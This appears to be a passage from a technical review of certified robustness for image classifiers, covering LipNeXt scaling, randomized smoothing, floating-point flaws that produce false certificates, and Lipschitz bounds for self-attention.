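To study scaling at lower cost, Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and measured CRA at radius 1. With fewer classes the task is easier, so these figures are higher than those for the full dataset. They first varied the width, which is the number of channels, in networks with 32 layers:

| Width | Clean accuracy | CRA at radius 1 |
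|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |

The weights are square matrices, so each row has about twice as many parameters as the one above. Each doubling added between 1.6 and 2.0 points of CRA, with no sign of levelling off up to a billion parameters. On the full dataset, going from one billion to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 at radius 36/255.

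Depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, CRA rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 24.7% with 16, 26.2% with 32 and 26.9% with 64, then slipped to 26.8% with 128. This looks like a plateau, but the evidence for it is weak. In a third experiment, Hu and colleagues held the total at a billion parameters and varied the shape:

| Layers and width | Clean accuracy | CRA at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, 8,192 wide | 49.5% | 28.6% |
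| 16 layers, 5,792 wide | 50.4% | 29.2% |
| 32 layers, 4,096 wide | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 64 layers, 2,896 wide | 51.2% | 29.6% |
| 128 layers, 2,048 wide | 50.1% | 28.9% |

The last row is the same configuration as the deepest network in the depth experiment, but its CRA is 28.9% here and 26.8% there. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If 28.9% is right, doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers still added two points. With either figure, 32 layers is the best depth for a billion parameters.

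Training time grows in proportion to model size. On a machine with eight H100 processors, the two-billion-parameter model takes 17.8 minutes per ImageNet epoch, exactly twice as long as the one-billion-parameter model. A hundred epochs of the larger model would take about 30 hours, or roughly 240 processor-hours. LiResNet, with 51 million parameters, takes only 5.3 minutes per epoch, but Hu and colleagues had to train it in 32-bit arithmetic because its values occasionally overflowed in a 16-bit format.

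### Synthetic images

On CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images, larger networks did not always have higher CRA. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised CRA by two points at 36/255 but lowered it by 2.6 points at 108/255. Hu and colleagues report that CRA fell when they made the network even larger, although clean accuracy kept rising. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network keeps its margins wide on the training images but not on new ones.

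The usual remedy is to add images from a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with noise and removes it step by step. The next table shows the effect on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| BRONet, 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
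| LipNeXt, 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Adding synthetic images raised BRONet's CRA by about eight points at the smallest radius and twelve at the largest. It also narrowed the differences between designs. With the added images, networks built from LOT, Cayley, Cholesky, SLL, SOC and BRO layers, or with a LiResNet-style penalty, all had a CRA between 76.4% and 78.3% at 36/255. The choice among these seven methods mattered far less than the extra images.

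Doubling LipNeXt to 512 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points and CRA at 36/255 by 2.5 points, but it raised CRA at the two larger radii by less than a point. On CIFAR-100, the same doubling raised clean accuracy by only 1.5 points but CRA at 36/255 by 4.0 points, to 55.2%.

More images also helped in other studies. Brau and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Altstidl and colleagues in which certified accuracy kept rising with the number of generated images, and a 2024 paper by Hu, Leino and colleagues with gains of up to 8%. They also describe a 2025 experiment in which Prach and Lampert varied the amount of CIFAR-10 training data. Each doubling added about 5% of CRA, so CRA grew logarithmically with the amount of data.

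If that 5% means percentage points, gaining ten more points would take four times as much data, and gaining twenty would take sixteen times as much. BRONet's gain of about eight points from synthetic images would then match the gain expected from roughly tripling the training data. The rule cannot hold indefinitely, because CRA can never exceed clean accuracy.

Adversarial training faces a similar limit. Brau and colleagues report that the most robust adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations in training, and reached 74% accuracy under attack, without any certificate. Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained that network, fitted a scaling law that predicts a ceiling of about 90%. Reaching it would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

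### Randomized smoothing also produces a Lipschitz function

Randomized smoothing adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value of an image x. Let p be the probability that the classifier assigns a noisy copy of x to a given class. The corresponding score is z = Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A probability of 50% gives z = 0, 84.1% gives z = 1 and 97.7% gives z = 2.

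Brau and colleagues restate a 2019 theorem by Salman and colleagues that z, as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any classifier. In the worst case, the class occupies everything on one side of a flat boundary at distance D from x. Noise carries x across the boundary only if its component towards the boundary exceeds D, so p = Φ(D/σ) and z = D/σ. Moving x towards the boundary by r reduces D by r and therefore z by r/σ. For a region of any other shape with the same p, moving x by r reduces z by at most r/σ.

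The certificate follows as it does for a 1-Lipschitz network. When the input moves by r, the winner's score falls by at most r/σ and a rival's rises by at most r/σ. The prediction therefore cannot change within

certified radius = (σ/2) · (z_A − z_B),

where A is the winning class and B the runner-up. This is the margin divided by twice the Lipschitz bound. The factor is 2 instead of √2 because the bound applies to each score separately, not to the whole list.

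No formula gives p for a neural network, so the certifier must estimate it by counting votes. This usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 forward passes per image, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026). The certifier then computes a lower confidence limit for the winner's probability and assumes the runner-up has all the remaining probability, which simplifies the radius to σ·z_A.

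For a radius of 1, the winner needs 84.1% of the votes at σ = 1, 97.7% at σ = 0.5 and 99.997% at σ = 0.25. 10,000 votes are too few to certify the last of these. Even if they all agree, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is 99.93%, which gives z = 3.2 and a radius of 0.8. Ten times as many votes would raise the radius only to 0.95.

Large radii therefore require a lot of noise, and ordinary classifiers perform poorly on noisy images. The original solution was to train the classifier on noisy images, which tends to lower its accuracy on clean ones. Carlini and colleagues instead used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters to remove the noise, then passed the result to BEiT-large. The theorem applies to any classifier, including this combination.

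### Accuracy against cost and certainty

*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) has the highest smoothing result at radius 1 on ImageNet, with 67.0% CRA and 80.2% clean accuracy. The method denoises each noisy copy 40 times, in ten steps each time, classifies the results with BEiT-large, and takes a vote. It still ranked first in a comparison by Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*.

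Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, came close with a single denoising step. They trained the classifier on the denoising errors most likely to mislead it. They measured a CRA of 64% on only 100 test images, so the margin of error is about nine points either way.

In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) replaced the denoiser and the classifier with a single network, rRCM, that labels a noisy image in one pass. They certified 500 images and measured the time on one A800 graphics processor.

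| Method | CRA at radius 1 | Work to certify one image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 22.4% | one forward pass | deterministic |
| rRCM, 10,000 noisy copies | 45.2% | 6 seconds | 99.9% confidence |
| rRCM, deeper, 100,000 copies | 51.2% | 1 minute 41 seconds | 99.9% confidence |
| DensePure | 67.0% | 36 minutes, as timed by Emmanouilidis and colleagues | high probability |

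DensePure outperforms LipNeXt partly because its classifier, BEiT-large, was trained on a much larger set of images. When Lei and colleagues rebuilt DensePure with a smaller classifier and five votes instead of 40, its CRA at radius 1 was only 38.4%, and certifying one image took 52 minutes. rRCM is a fairer comparison because it was trained on ImageNet, and its CRA is still more than twice LipNeXt's. If each doubling of parameters added 1.3 points, LipNeXt would need about 22 more doublings to match rRCM, or several million times as many parameters.

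Smoothing also has higher CRA at small radii. DensePure's CRA at radius 0.5 is 77.8%. An image certified at radius 0.5 is also certified at smaller radii, so DensePure's CRA at 36/255 is at least 77.8%, compared with 41.2% for LipNeXt. The gap is smaller on CIFAR-10, where rRCM has a CRA of 61.4% at radius 0.5 and therefore at least 61.4% at 108/255 (about 0.42), compared with 55.8% for the best LipNeXt.

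Smoothing also involves a tradeoff between accuracy at small radii and accuracy at large radii. A high noise level allows large radii but blurs the image, and a low one does the reverse, so published tables usually combine results from several noise levels. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) lets the noise level vary between inputs and reports strong results at both small and large radii with a modest increase in computation.

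Smoothing is slow enough to limit research. At 36 minutes per image, certifying the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would take one processor about three and a half years, which explains the small test samples. Even the six-second version would be too slow on that hardware for a camera that must classify many frames per second.

Hu and colleagues also object to the error rate. At 99.9% confidence, up to one certificate in a thousand may be false, which they consider unacceptable where security is critical. They add that higher confidence requires many more noisy copies. But if all 10,000 votes on an image agree, cutting the permitted error from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.2σ to 3.0σ. The objection is stronger if an attacker can submit the same input repeatedly, since each attempt draws new noise and is another chance of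 a false certificate.

Some methods try to combine the advantages of both approaches by replacing a proved quantity with an estimate. Emmanouilidis and colleagues report 45.7% at radius 1 on ImageNet, about twice LipNeXt's result, using a pretrained image encoder and its local Lipschitz constant. However, they estimate that constant with CLEVER, a sampling technique that can miss the steepest slope and so overstate the radius.

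Lin and colleagues avoid most of the forward passes by treating the network as linear near the input and approximating the distribution of its noisy predictions. They report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. But their confidence interval applies to the approximate distribution, so the certificate is only as reliable as that approximation. Neither method gives the kind of guarantee that LipNeXt or standard smoothing does.

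### Do small certificates matter?

Some researchers doubt that a guarantee against small perturbations has much practical value. Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that real attackers seldom have to keep their changes imperceptible. For example, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. The ImageNet radii support this objection, since even a radius of 1 does not cover stickers, changes of viewpoint or a one-level change in brightness.

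Mangal, Leino and colleagues answered such doubts in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023). Several of them, including Leino, Hu and Fredrikson, also develop Lipschitz networks. They argue that resistance to small perturbations is a minimum requirement for safety-critical uses. An attacker who can alter a digital image directly may well prefer a change that nobody notices, and a classifier that fails under such changes is unsafe even if it withstands other attacks. Small certificates are therefore necessary for some uses, but not sufficient. A developer who chooses LipNeXt over BEiT-large also accepts many more ordinary mistakes, and the argument doesn't show that the certificates are worth that loss of accuracy.

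They also argue that certificates end the contest between attacks and defences, and Lei and colleagues give the same reason for working on certified methods. This is true within the certified radius. An attacker can still make larger changes, so the proof's value depends on whether something else, such as a human reviewer or a limit on access to the input, rules them out.

Mangal and colleagues also suggest that accuracy, robustness and certifiability may not be fundamentally in conflict. The signed-distance construction supports this in theory, because it leaves every prediction unchanged. Results on CIFAR-10 are moving in that direction. The largest LipNeXt reaches 92.7% clean accuracy, compared with 97.9% for the ordinary transformer that Xiao and colleagues used there. On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt is still 32 points behind BEiT-large.

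## Does the guarantee survive real computer arithmetic?

The formula for the certified radius, M / (L·√2), comes from a theorem about real numbers, but the programs that compute the radius and run the network round their results. The guarantee can fail if the computed value of L is too low, rounding errors change the network's scores, or the code has a bug. Any of these can lead to a false certificate, meaning that some input within the certified radius gets a different prediction.

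### Bounding the norm from the wrong side

GloRo, CPL and LiResNet estimate spectral norms by power iteration. If the iteration stops too early, it underestimates the norm, which makes the certified radius too large. Convergence is slow when the two largest singular values are close together. Power iteration can also fail if the random starting vector is perpendicular to the direction that the matrix stretches most.

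Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, introduced a method that approaches the norm from above. It relies on two facts:

- The spectral norm of MᵀM, called the Gram matrix of M, is the square of the spectral norm of M.
- The spectral norm of a matrix is never larger than its Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

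The method starts with M and replaces the current matrix with its Gram matrix k times. It then computes the Frobenius norm and takes the square root k times. The result is never below the spectral norm of M. It tightens quickly as k grows because each round squares the singular values, so the largest soon dominates the Frobenius norm.

For M = diag(1, 0.9), the Frobenius norm is 1.345. One round gives diag(1, 0.81), whose Frobenius norm is 1.287, so the bound on M is √1.287 = 1.134. A second round lowers the bound to 1.046.

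Suppose a network has ten of these layers in a row. The first coordinate passes through unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1, and a margin of 0.5 gives a certified radius of 0.35. The table shows the radius each method would give when power iteration starts from a vector with equal coordinates.

| Rounds | Norm by power iteration | Reported radius | Norm by Gram iteration | Reported radius |
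|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.951 | 0.58 | 1.345 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.962 | 0.52 | 1.134 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.971 | 0.47 | 1.046 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 0.44 | 1.011 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.990 | 0.39 | 1.000 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.36 | 1.000 | 0.35 |

One round of power iteration underestimates each norm by less than 4%, but the errors multiply across ten layers and inflate the radius by 48%. Stopping Gram iteration early is safe because it only makes the radius smaller than necessary.

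In an experiment by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration converged to numerical precision in fewer than 12 rounds, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. Each Gram round takes more computation because it multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector. The program must also rescale the matrix to keep its entries from overflowing, and the result is an upper bound only if the program undoes that rescaling at the end.

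### Three flaws in the GloRo code

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) report three ways to get false certificates from the certifier that Leino and colleagues published with GloRo.

The most damaging bug was in power iteration. In each round, the code divided a vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹ to avoid division by zero. If a layer's weights are tiny, the vector's length can be smaller than 10⁻⁹. The division then leaves the vector too short, which makes the estimated norm too low.

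To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier to 98.45% accuracy without robustness training. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes cancel out, so the network's predictions and its true Lipschitz constant stayed essentially the same. But the code used power iteration only for the layers before the last, so it underestimated the shrunken layer's Lipschitz constant without overestimating the enlarged layer's to compensate.

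The GloRo code then reported a CRA of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test images it had certified. Someone could use this trick to publish a model with an impressive but false robustness guarantee, and anyone who checked the model with the GloRo code would get the same false result.

The second flaw was in how the code handled ties. To find the runner-up, it should have excluded only the winning class, but it excluded every class with the same score as the winner. If all the scores were equal, no runner-up remained and the code certified the prediction at any radius. Such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary, so its true radius is zero. Tobler and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows a network's weights can search for such inputs, and they found some for all three image classifiers they tested.

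The third flaw came from rounding. With weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the computed Lipschitz constant was exactly 0, so the code certified every prediction at every radius.

These flaws matter most when someone chooses the weights or inputs maliciously. On three networks trained normally with GloRo, the code's CRA was at most 0.22 points above the value Tobler and colleagues later proved. They consider the code good enough for training but recommend a verified certifier for safety-critical use.

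### What the verified certifier proves

Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks mathematically whether code meets its specification. The certifier's specification requires that if the program certifies a list of scores at distance ε, any input that produces those scores keeps its predicted class under every change of size up to ε.

The proof covers the Gram iteration, the square roots and the final comparison of margins. It assumes a few standard mathematical facts, including the two that Gram iteration relies on. The program stores numbers as exact fractions. It shortens long fractions to keep the calculation manageable, and adds a bound on the resulting error to the norm.

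Computing the norms took 17 minutes for a handwritten-digit network with about 216,000 weights, and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network with about 1.8 million. This is needed only once per network, and certifying each prediction then takes about 8 milliseconds. The larger LipNeXt has more than a thousand times as many weights as the CIFAR-10 network. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and the CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy is 57.7%.

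Even a correct certifier can be run on the wrong network. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out in *TorchLean* that developers often convert a trained model to another format before verifying it, and the converted model may behave differently from the deployed one. For example, the two may pad the edges of an image differently.

The three-weight kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), for example, preserves every distance between inputs on a row of three pixels that wraps around. If the deployed program instead centres the kernel and pads the ends with zeros, the layer can amplify a difference by 8%, so a certificate that assumes wrap-around could be false. George and colleagues try to prevent this mismatch by running and verifying the network from a single definition written in the proof assistant Lean, but their proof does not yet cover their fast GPU routines.

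### Rounding in the network itself

The Dafny proof also assumes that the network computes its scores exactly. Real networks usually run in float32, which has about seven significant digits, or in a shorter format.

Researchers had already used rounding errors to attack other kinds of certificates. In 2021, Jia and Rinard found false certificates from complete verifiers by searching for inputs almost exactly at the certified distance from the decision boundary. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein extended such attacks to linear classifiers, whose radius has an exact formula, and to a verifier that gives conservative radii. They proposed computing the radius with rounded interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for each number. This accounts for rounding errors in the radius calculation, but errors in the network's scores need separate treatment.

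Lipschitz certificates usually understate the distance to the decision boundary, and this slack might absorb rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on the Dafny certifier he helped write. He found 30 false certificates for each of the three image networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, his search found no 8-bit image that refuted a certificate for an ordinary test image.

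Murray then altered the digit network by adding one million to every value in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and they do not affect the Lipschitz bound. But near one million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 1/16 apart, so the output layer's sums have large rounding errors that remain after the subtraction. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, he found an image within that radius that the network classified differently. The same attack on CIFAR-10 refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

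A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this. Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are arbitrarily close together, so no finite constant covers the computed function. Murray instead keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds a separate allowance for rounding. A prediction is certified at a distance ε if, for every rival class,

computed margin − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

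L bounds how fast the gap to that rival can change. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within ε. The method calculates both error bounds layer by layer and checks that no number can overflow.

Murray also moved the slow part of Gram iteration from exact fractions to float64 and added a proved bound on its rounding error. Computing the norms for the CIFAR-10 network then took 19.5 seconds on a laptop instead of many hours. The next table shows how much the rounding allowance lowers CRA in float32. The last column uses an extra float64 run of the network on each image to measure some quantities that the standard method bounds by their worst case.

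| Test set and radius | CRA ignoring rounding | CRA with rounding allowance | CRA with extra float64 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing), 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The method rejected all the false certificates from his earlier tests and certified nothing on the maliciously altered networks. It lowers CRA a lot on CIFAR-10 because the rounding allowance grows with the length of the input vector. That length averages 29.2 on CIFAR-10, about 207 times the certified radius. On a handwritten-character task where the ratio was 35, a network with the same hidden layers lost less than one point of CRA.

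Floating-point precision matters even more. The allowance for rounding error removed no certificates on any network in float64, but in float16 the method certified nothing. The error bounds are useful only if the number of terms in each sum, multiplied by the format's relative rounding error, is well below 1. For a sum over CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values in float16, that product is 1.5.

A computer has checked the proofs of Murray's theorems, but the certifier he used in the experiments is an unverified Python program, so it could contain ordinary bugs. However, its calculation without the rounding allowance exactly matched the Dafny program's reference results.

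### What a sound certificate for LipNeXt would require

LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits and a relative rounding error of up to 0.4%. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/256 apart, or about one level of an 8-bit image. If every value in an ImageNet image shifts equally, a radius of 36/255 allows each value to change by far less than that. Hu and colleagues limit the error from truncating the matrix exponential by resetting the singular values once per epoch, but they don't report the norms of the final matrices or a bound on rounding error in the forward pass.

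The norms are the easier part to check. In the published code, each block multiplies by R and then by a single matrix that combines M and Rᵀ, so a network with 32 blocks uses 64 matrices. A checker should bound their norms after the matrices are rounded to the format used for prediction, because rounding can push an orthogonal matrix's norm slightly above 1. If each norm were 1.002, the product would be 1.14, and every radius calculated with L = 1 would be 14% too large. The operator could correct this by setting L to the measured product. The first and last layers need the same check.

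Gram iteration works for this, although it is slowest on orthogonal matrices because all their singular values are equal. At the larger LipNeXt's width of 5,792, the bound after 12 rounds is 0.1% too high per matrix, which compounds to 7% over all 64 matrices. Each further round halves the excess, so after 20 rounds the total excess is about 0.03%.

Rounding in the forward pass is harder to bound. Murray's method suits parts of LipNeXt, because shifting channels and taking absolute values involve no rounding. The pooling step would need its own error term. The main difficulty is the size of the matrices and images. A 224-by-224 colour image with values near 0.5 has a Euclidean length of about 194, and orthogonal layers preserve that length.

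Murray's formula bounds the float32 rounding error in a single layer at about 4 for an orthogonal matrix of width 5,792 with weights of similar size throughout. Certifying a radius of 1 requires a margin of 1.41, so allowing for an error that large would rule out nearly every certificate. The formula would be useless for bfloat16 sums. Graphics processors commonly multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, which is more accurate, and Murray leaves that case to future work.

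In float64, the same formula gives an error of less than 0.00000001 per layer. A developer could train LipNeXt in bfloat16, convert the finished weights to float64 without further rounding, and certify that version. The guarantee would apply only if the deployed model also ran in float64, which would use more memory and time per prediction. Actual float32 errors are probably far smaller than the worst case because rounding errors in long sums tend to cancel, but a deterministic certificate cannot rely on this cancellation without a proof.

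## Why does attention resist a Lipschitz bound, and what can replace it?

The Lipschitz networks described so far use matrices, convolutions, shifts and simple activations, all of which have finite Lipschitz constants. A transformer also uses self-attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant.

A transformer turns its input into a sequence of tokens, each a list of numbers. A token represents a word or part of a word in a language model, and a small patch of the image in a vision transformer. The network is a stack of blocks. In each block, self-attention moves information between tokens, then a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. A residual connection adds the input of each of these two parts to its output, and a normalization step keeps the tokens at a similar size. Designers can build the feed-forward network from 1-Lipschitz layers because it consists of matrices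 and activations, but self-attention, normalization and residual connections all need changes.

### Why the slope of attention has no limit

Self-attention multiplies each token by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score between tokens i and j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by √k, where k is the number of entries in each. Softmax turns token i's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output for token i is the weighted average of all the values. Transformers run several such computations, called heads, in parallel.

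*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proved that self-attention is not Lipschitz under any of the usual distances. A case with three tokens shows why. Let the tokens be the numbers t, c and −c, and let all the matrices equal 1, so that the score between two tokens is their product.

At t = 0, all the first token's scores are 0, so it gives each token a weight of 1/3 and its output is 0. Suppose c = 10 and t rises to 0.1. The scores become 0.01, 1 and −1, the weights shift towards the token at 10, and the output rises to 5.8, which is 58 times as far as the input moved. With c = 100, raising t from 0 to 0.01 moves the output to 57.5, which is 5,750 times as far.

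At t = 0, the slope of the first output with respect to t is 2c²/3 + 1/3. The term 2c²/3 is the variance of the three tokens, and it grows without limit as c grows. In general, a token at zero averages all the others equally. A small move shifts its attention towards one side, which changes the average more when the other tokens are further apart. Kim and colleagues found that adding bias terms to the queries and keys does not help.

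The example always has three tokens, so the problem must come from their size, although Luo and colleagues attribute it to sequence length, which has no upper limit. The difficulty arises because attention multiplies tokens by one another to get the weights, then multiplies the weights by the tokens again. Softmax is not the cause, since *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) proves that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/2.

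### Normalization and residual connections

Normalization seems to solve this by limiting token size. The standard version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Before a learned rescaling, the result always has the same length, so a value like c = 100 cannot reach the attention layer.

LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation can greatly amplify small differences between inputs. For any positive s, it turns the token (s, −s) into (1, −1) and (−s, s) into (−1, 1). With s = 0.001, the inputs are 0.0028 apart and the outputs are 2.8 apart, a thousand times farther. Brau and colleagues note that this amplification grows without limit as the spread of the entries approaches zero. Implementations usually add a small constant to the variance, often 0.00001, which caps the factor at about 316. A transformer with 12 blocks has at least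 24 normalization steps, and multiplying the caps for 24 steps gives a factor of about 10⁶⁰.

Residual connections also inflate the bound, because each one can double the difference between two inputs. Over 24 of them, the bound grows to 2²⁴, or about 17 million. The true constant is probably much smaller, but a certificate can only use a smaller bound if it has been proven.

### Bounds for tokens of limited size

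If every token has a length of at most R, attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant. *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) derived an early bound of this kind. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved a much tighter one for sequences of n tokens and a single head:

Lipschitz constant ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²·R⁴·(4n + 1) + n).

V is the value matrix, and A combines the query and key matrices with the factor 1/√k. The bound grows with the square root of the sequence length and, for tokens with large norms, with the square of the norm. If V and A both have a spectral norm of 1, the bound is 39 for 100 tokens of norm 1. It rises to 387 for 10,000 such tokens, and to about 3,470 for 100 tokens of norm 10.

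The √n arises when all n tokens put their full attention on the same token. Moving that token by r then moves all n outputs by r, a Euclidean distance of √n·r. Castin and colleagues proved that the worst case does grow this fast up to a certain sequence length. They calculated that, for trained BERT and GPT-2, this length is far beyond any real text. They also give a bound that does not depend on n, but it grows exponentially with R². At the token sizes they measured, it would be more than 10⁸⁹ times the norm of V.

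On real text the growth was slower. Castin and colleagues fed BERT passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and measured how strongly single attention layers could amplify a tiny change. The amplification grew roughly as n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens, so it doubled when the passage was 16 times as long. On inputs they constructed to be sensitive, it grew as √n. In trained GPT-2, it sometimes grew even faster, apparently because longer passages had larger token vectors after normalization.

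In principle, a designer could make attention 1-Lipschitz by dividing its output by its Lipschitz bound. Castin and colleagues warn that a divisor large enough for every sequence length would leave the layer with almost no effect on short sequences. A vision transformer that always uses the same number of patches avoids this problem, but its bound still depends on token size.

### What a bound near one input can prove

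Castin and colleagues' bound covers all attention patterns, including the worst. Yudin and colleagues derived one that uses the pattern at a particular input X:

slope at X ≤ ‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2·‖X‖²·‖A‖·m).

P is the matrix of attention weights, and m is the largest spectral norm of diag(p) − ppᵀ over the rows p of P. The number m measures how easily the weights shift. For a single row, this spectral norm is 1/2 when the token splits its attention equally between two tokens, 1/n when it spreads its attention evenly over all n tokens, and close to 0 when it puts almost all of it on one token. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, this bound was tighter than earlier ones across the heads and layers of ViT-L, a large vision transformer.

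They also added a penalty on m to training. On CIFAR-100, this raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 2.1% to 3.6% under AutoAttack, which could change each input value by up to 2/255, but lowered clean accuracy from 91.1% to 88.8%. The penalty provides no certificate, and the network still misclassified nearly every attacked image.

The slope at one input isn't enough to certify a prediction over any distance, because the slope can change sharply nearby. In the three-token example with c = 10, the slope of the first output with respect to t is 0.009 at t = 1, where nearly all the attention is on the token at 10, but 67 at t = 0. A certificate needs a bound on the slope that holds throughout the region around the input, and computing one for a deep network requires tracking how that region grows from layer to layer. This computation has to be repeated for every new input, and the resulting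 bound may be too large to certify anything. A 1-Lipschitz architecture avoids this computation because its bound holds for every input.

*Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* (Havens, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) derives such regional limits for ordinary attention. Its method, LoFAST, bounds how far the output can move from its current value if the input moves by at most ε. LoFAST splits this change into the effect of the changed tokens under the old attention weights, which it computes exactly, and the effect of the changed weights, which it bounds from above. The prediction is certified if the margin is more than √2 times the final limit. The other layers must be 1-Lipschitz, so a network with standard LayerNorm does not qualify.

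For a single attention layer with a residual connection, LoFAST gave a nearly tight bound. At ε = 0.1, it proved that the output could move by at most 0.294, and a gradient search found a perturbation that moved it by 0.286. An earlier method based on a local Lipschitz constant gave a bound of 197. But one layer can still nearly triple a perturbation, and if each of five layers amplified it as much as LoFAST's bound allows, the total amplification would be about 220-fold.

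Havens and colleagues compared LoFAST with α,β-CROWN, a general-purpose verifier, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used small vision transformers because the verifier ran out of memory on models with six or more layers.

| Layers | Method | CRA at 0.02 | CRA at 0.05 | CRA at 0.1 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | LoFAST | 29.1% | 16.0% | 3.0% | 0.055 |
| 3 | α,β-CROWN | 41.2% | 14.1% | failed | 6.7 |
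| 4 | LoFAST | 28.9% | 11.9% | 0.8% | 0.077 |
| 4 | α,β-CROWN | 42.9% | failed | failed | 13.3 |
| 5 | LoFAST | 27.6% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.094 |
| 5 | α,β-CROWN | 44.7% | failed | failed | 20.4 |

Running LoFAST first and the verifier on the remaining images raised the three-layer network's CRA at radius 0.05 to 20.0%. LipNeXt reaches 73.2% on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 (0.141), which is larger than any radius in the table. LipNeXt is a far larger network, so the gap does not measure the effect of attention alone. Still, LoFAST certified fewer images with each added layer, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network keeps the same bound at any depth.

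### Changing the formula

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a squared distance. In their version, the weight that token i gives to token j is proportional to

exp(−‖W·xᵢ − W·xⱼ‖² / √k).

The same matrix W produces both queries and keys, so each token is at distance zero from itself, and distant tokens get exponentially small weights. In the three-token example, the tokens at 10 and −10 would each get a weight of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, too small to shift the output noticeably. Kim and colleagues proved that the layer is Lipschitz for any fixed sequence length, and that it can lose this property if queries and keys use different matrices.

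Many distant tokens together can still outweigh a nearby one, so the bound depends on the sequence length n, growing as √n·log n for Euclidean distance. For 1,000 tokens and a single head with k = 64, the bound is about 74 if every matrix has spectral norm 1. Dividing the layer's output by 74 would make it 1-Lipschitz but would also shrink its contribution.

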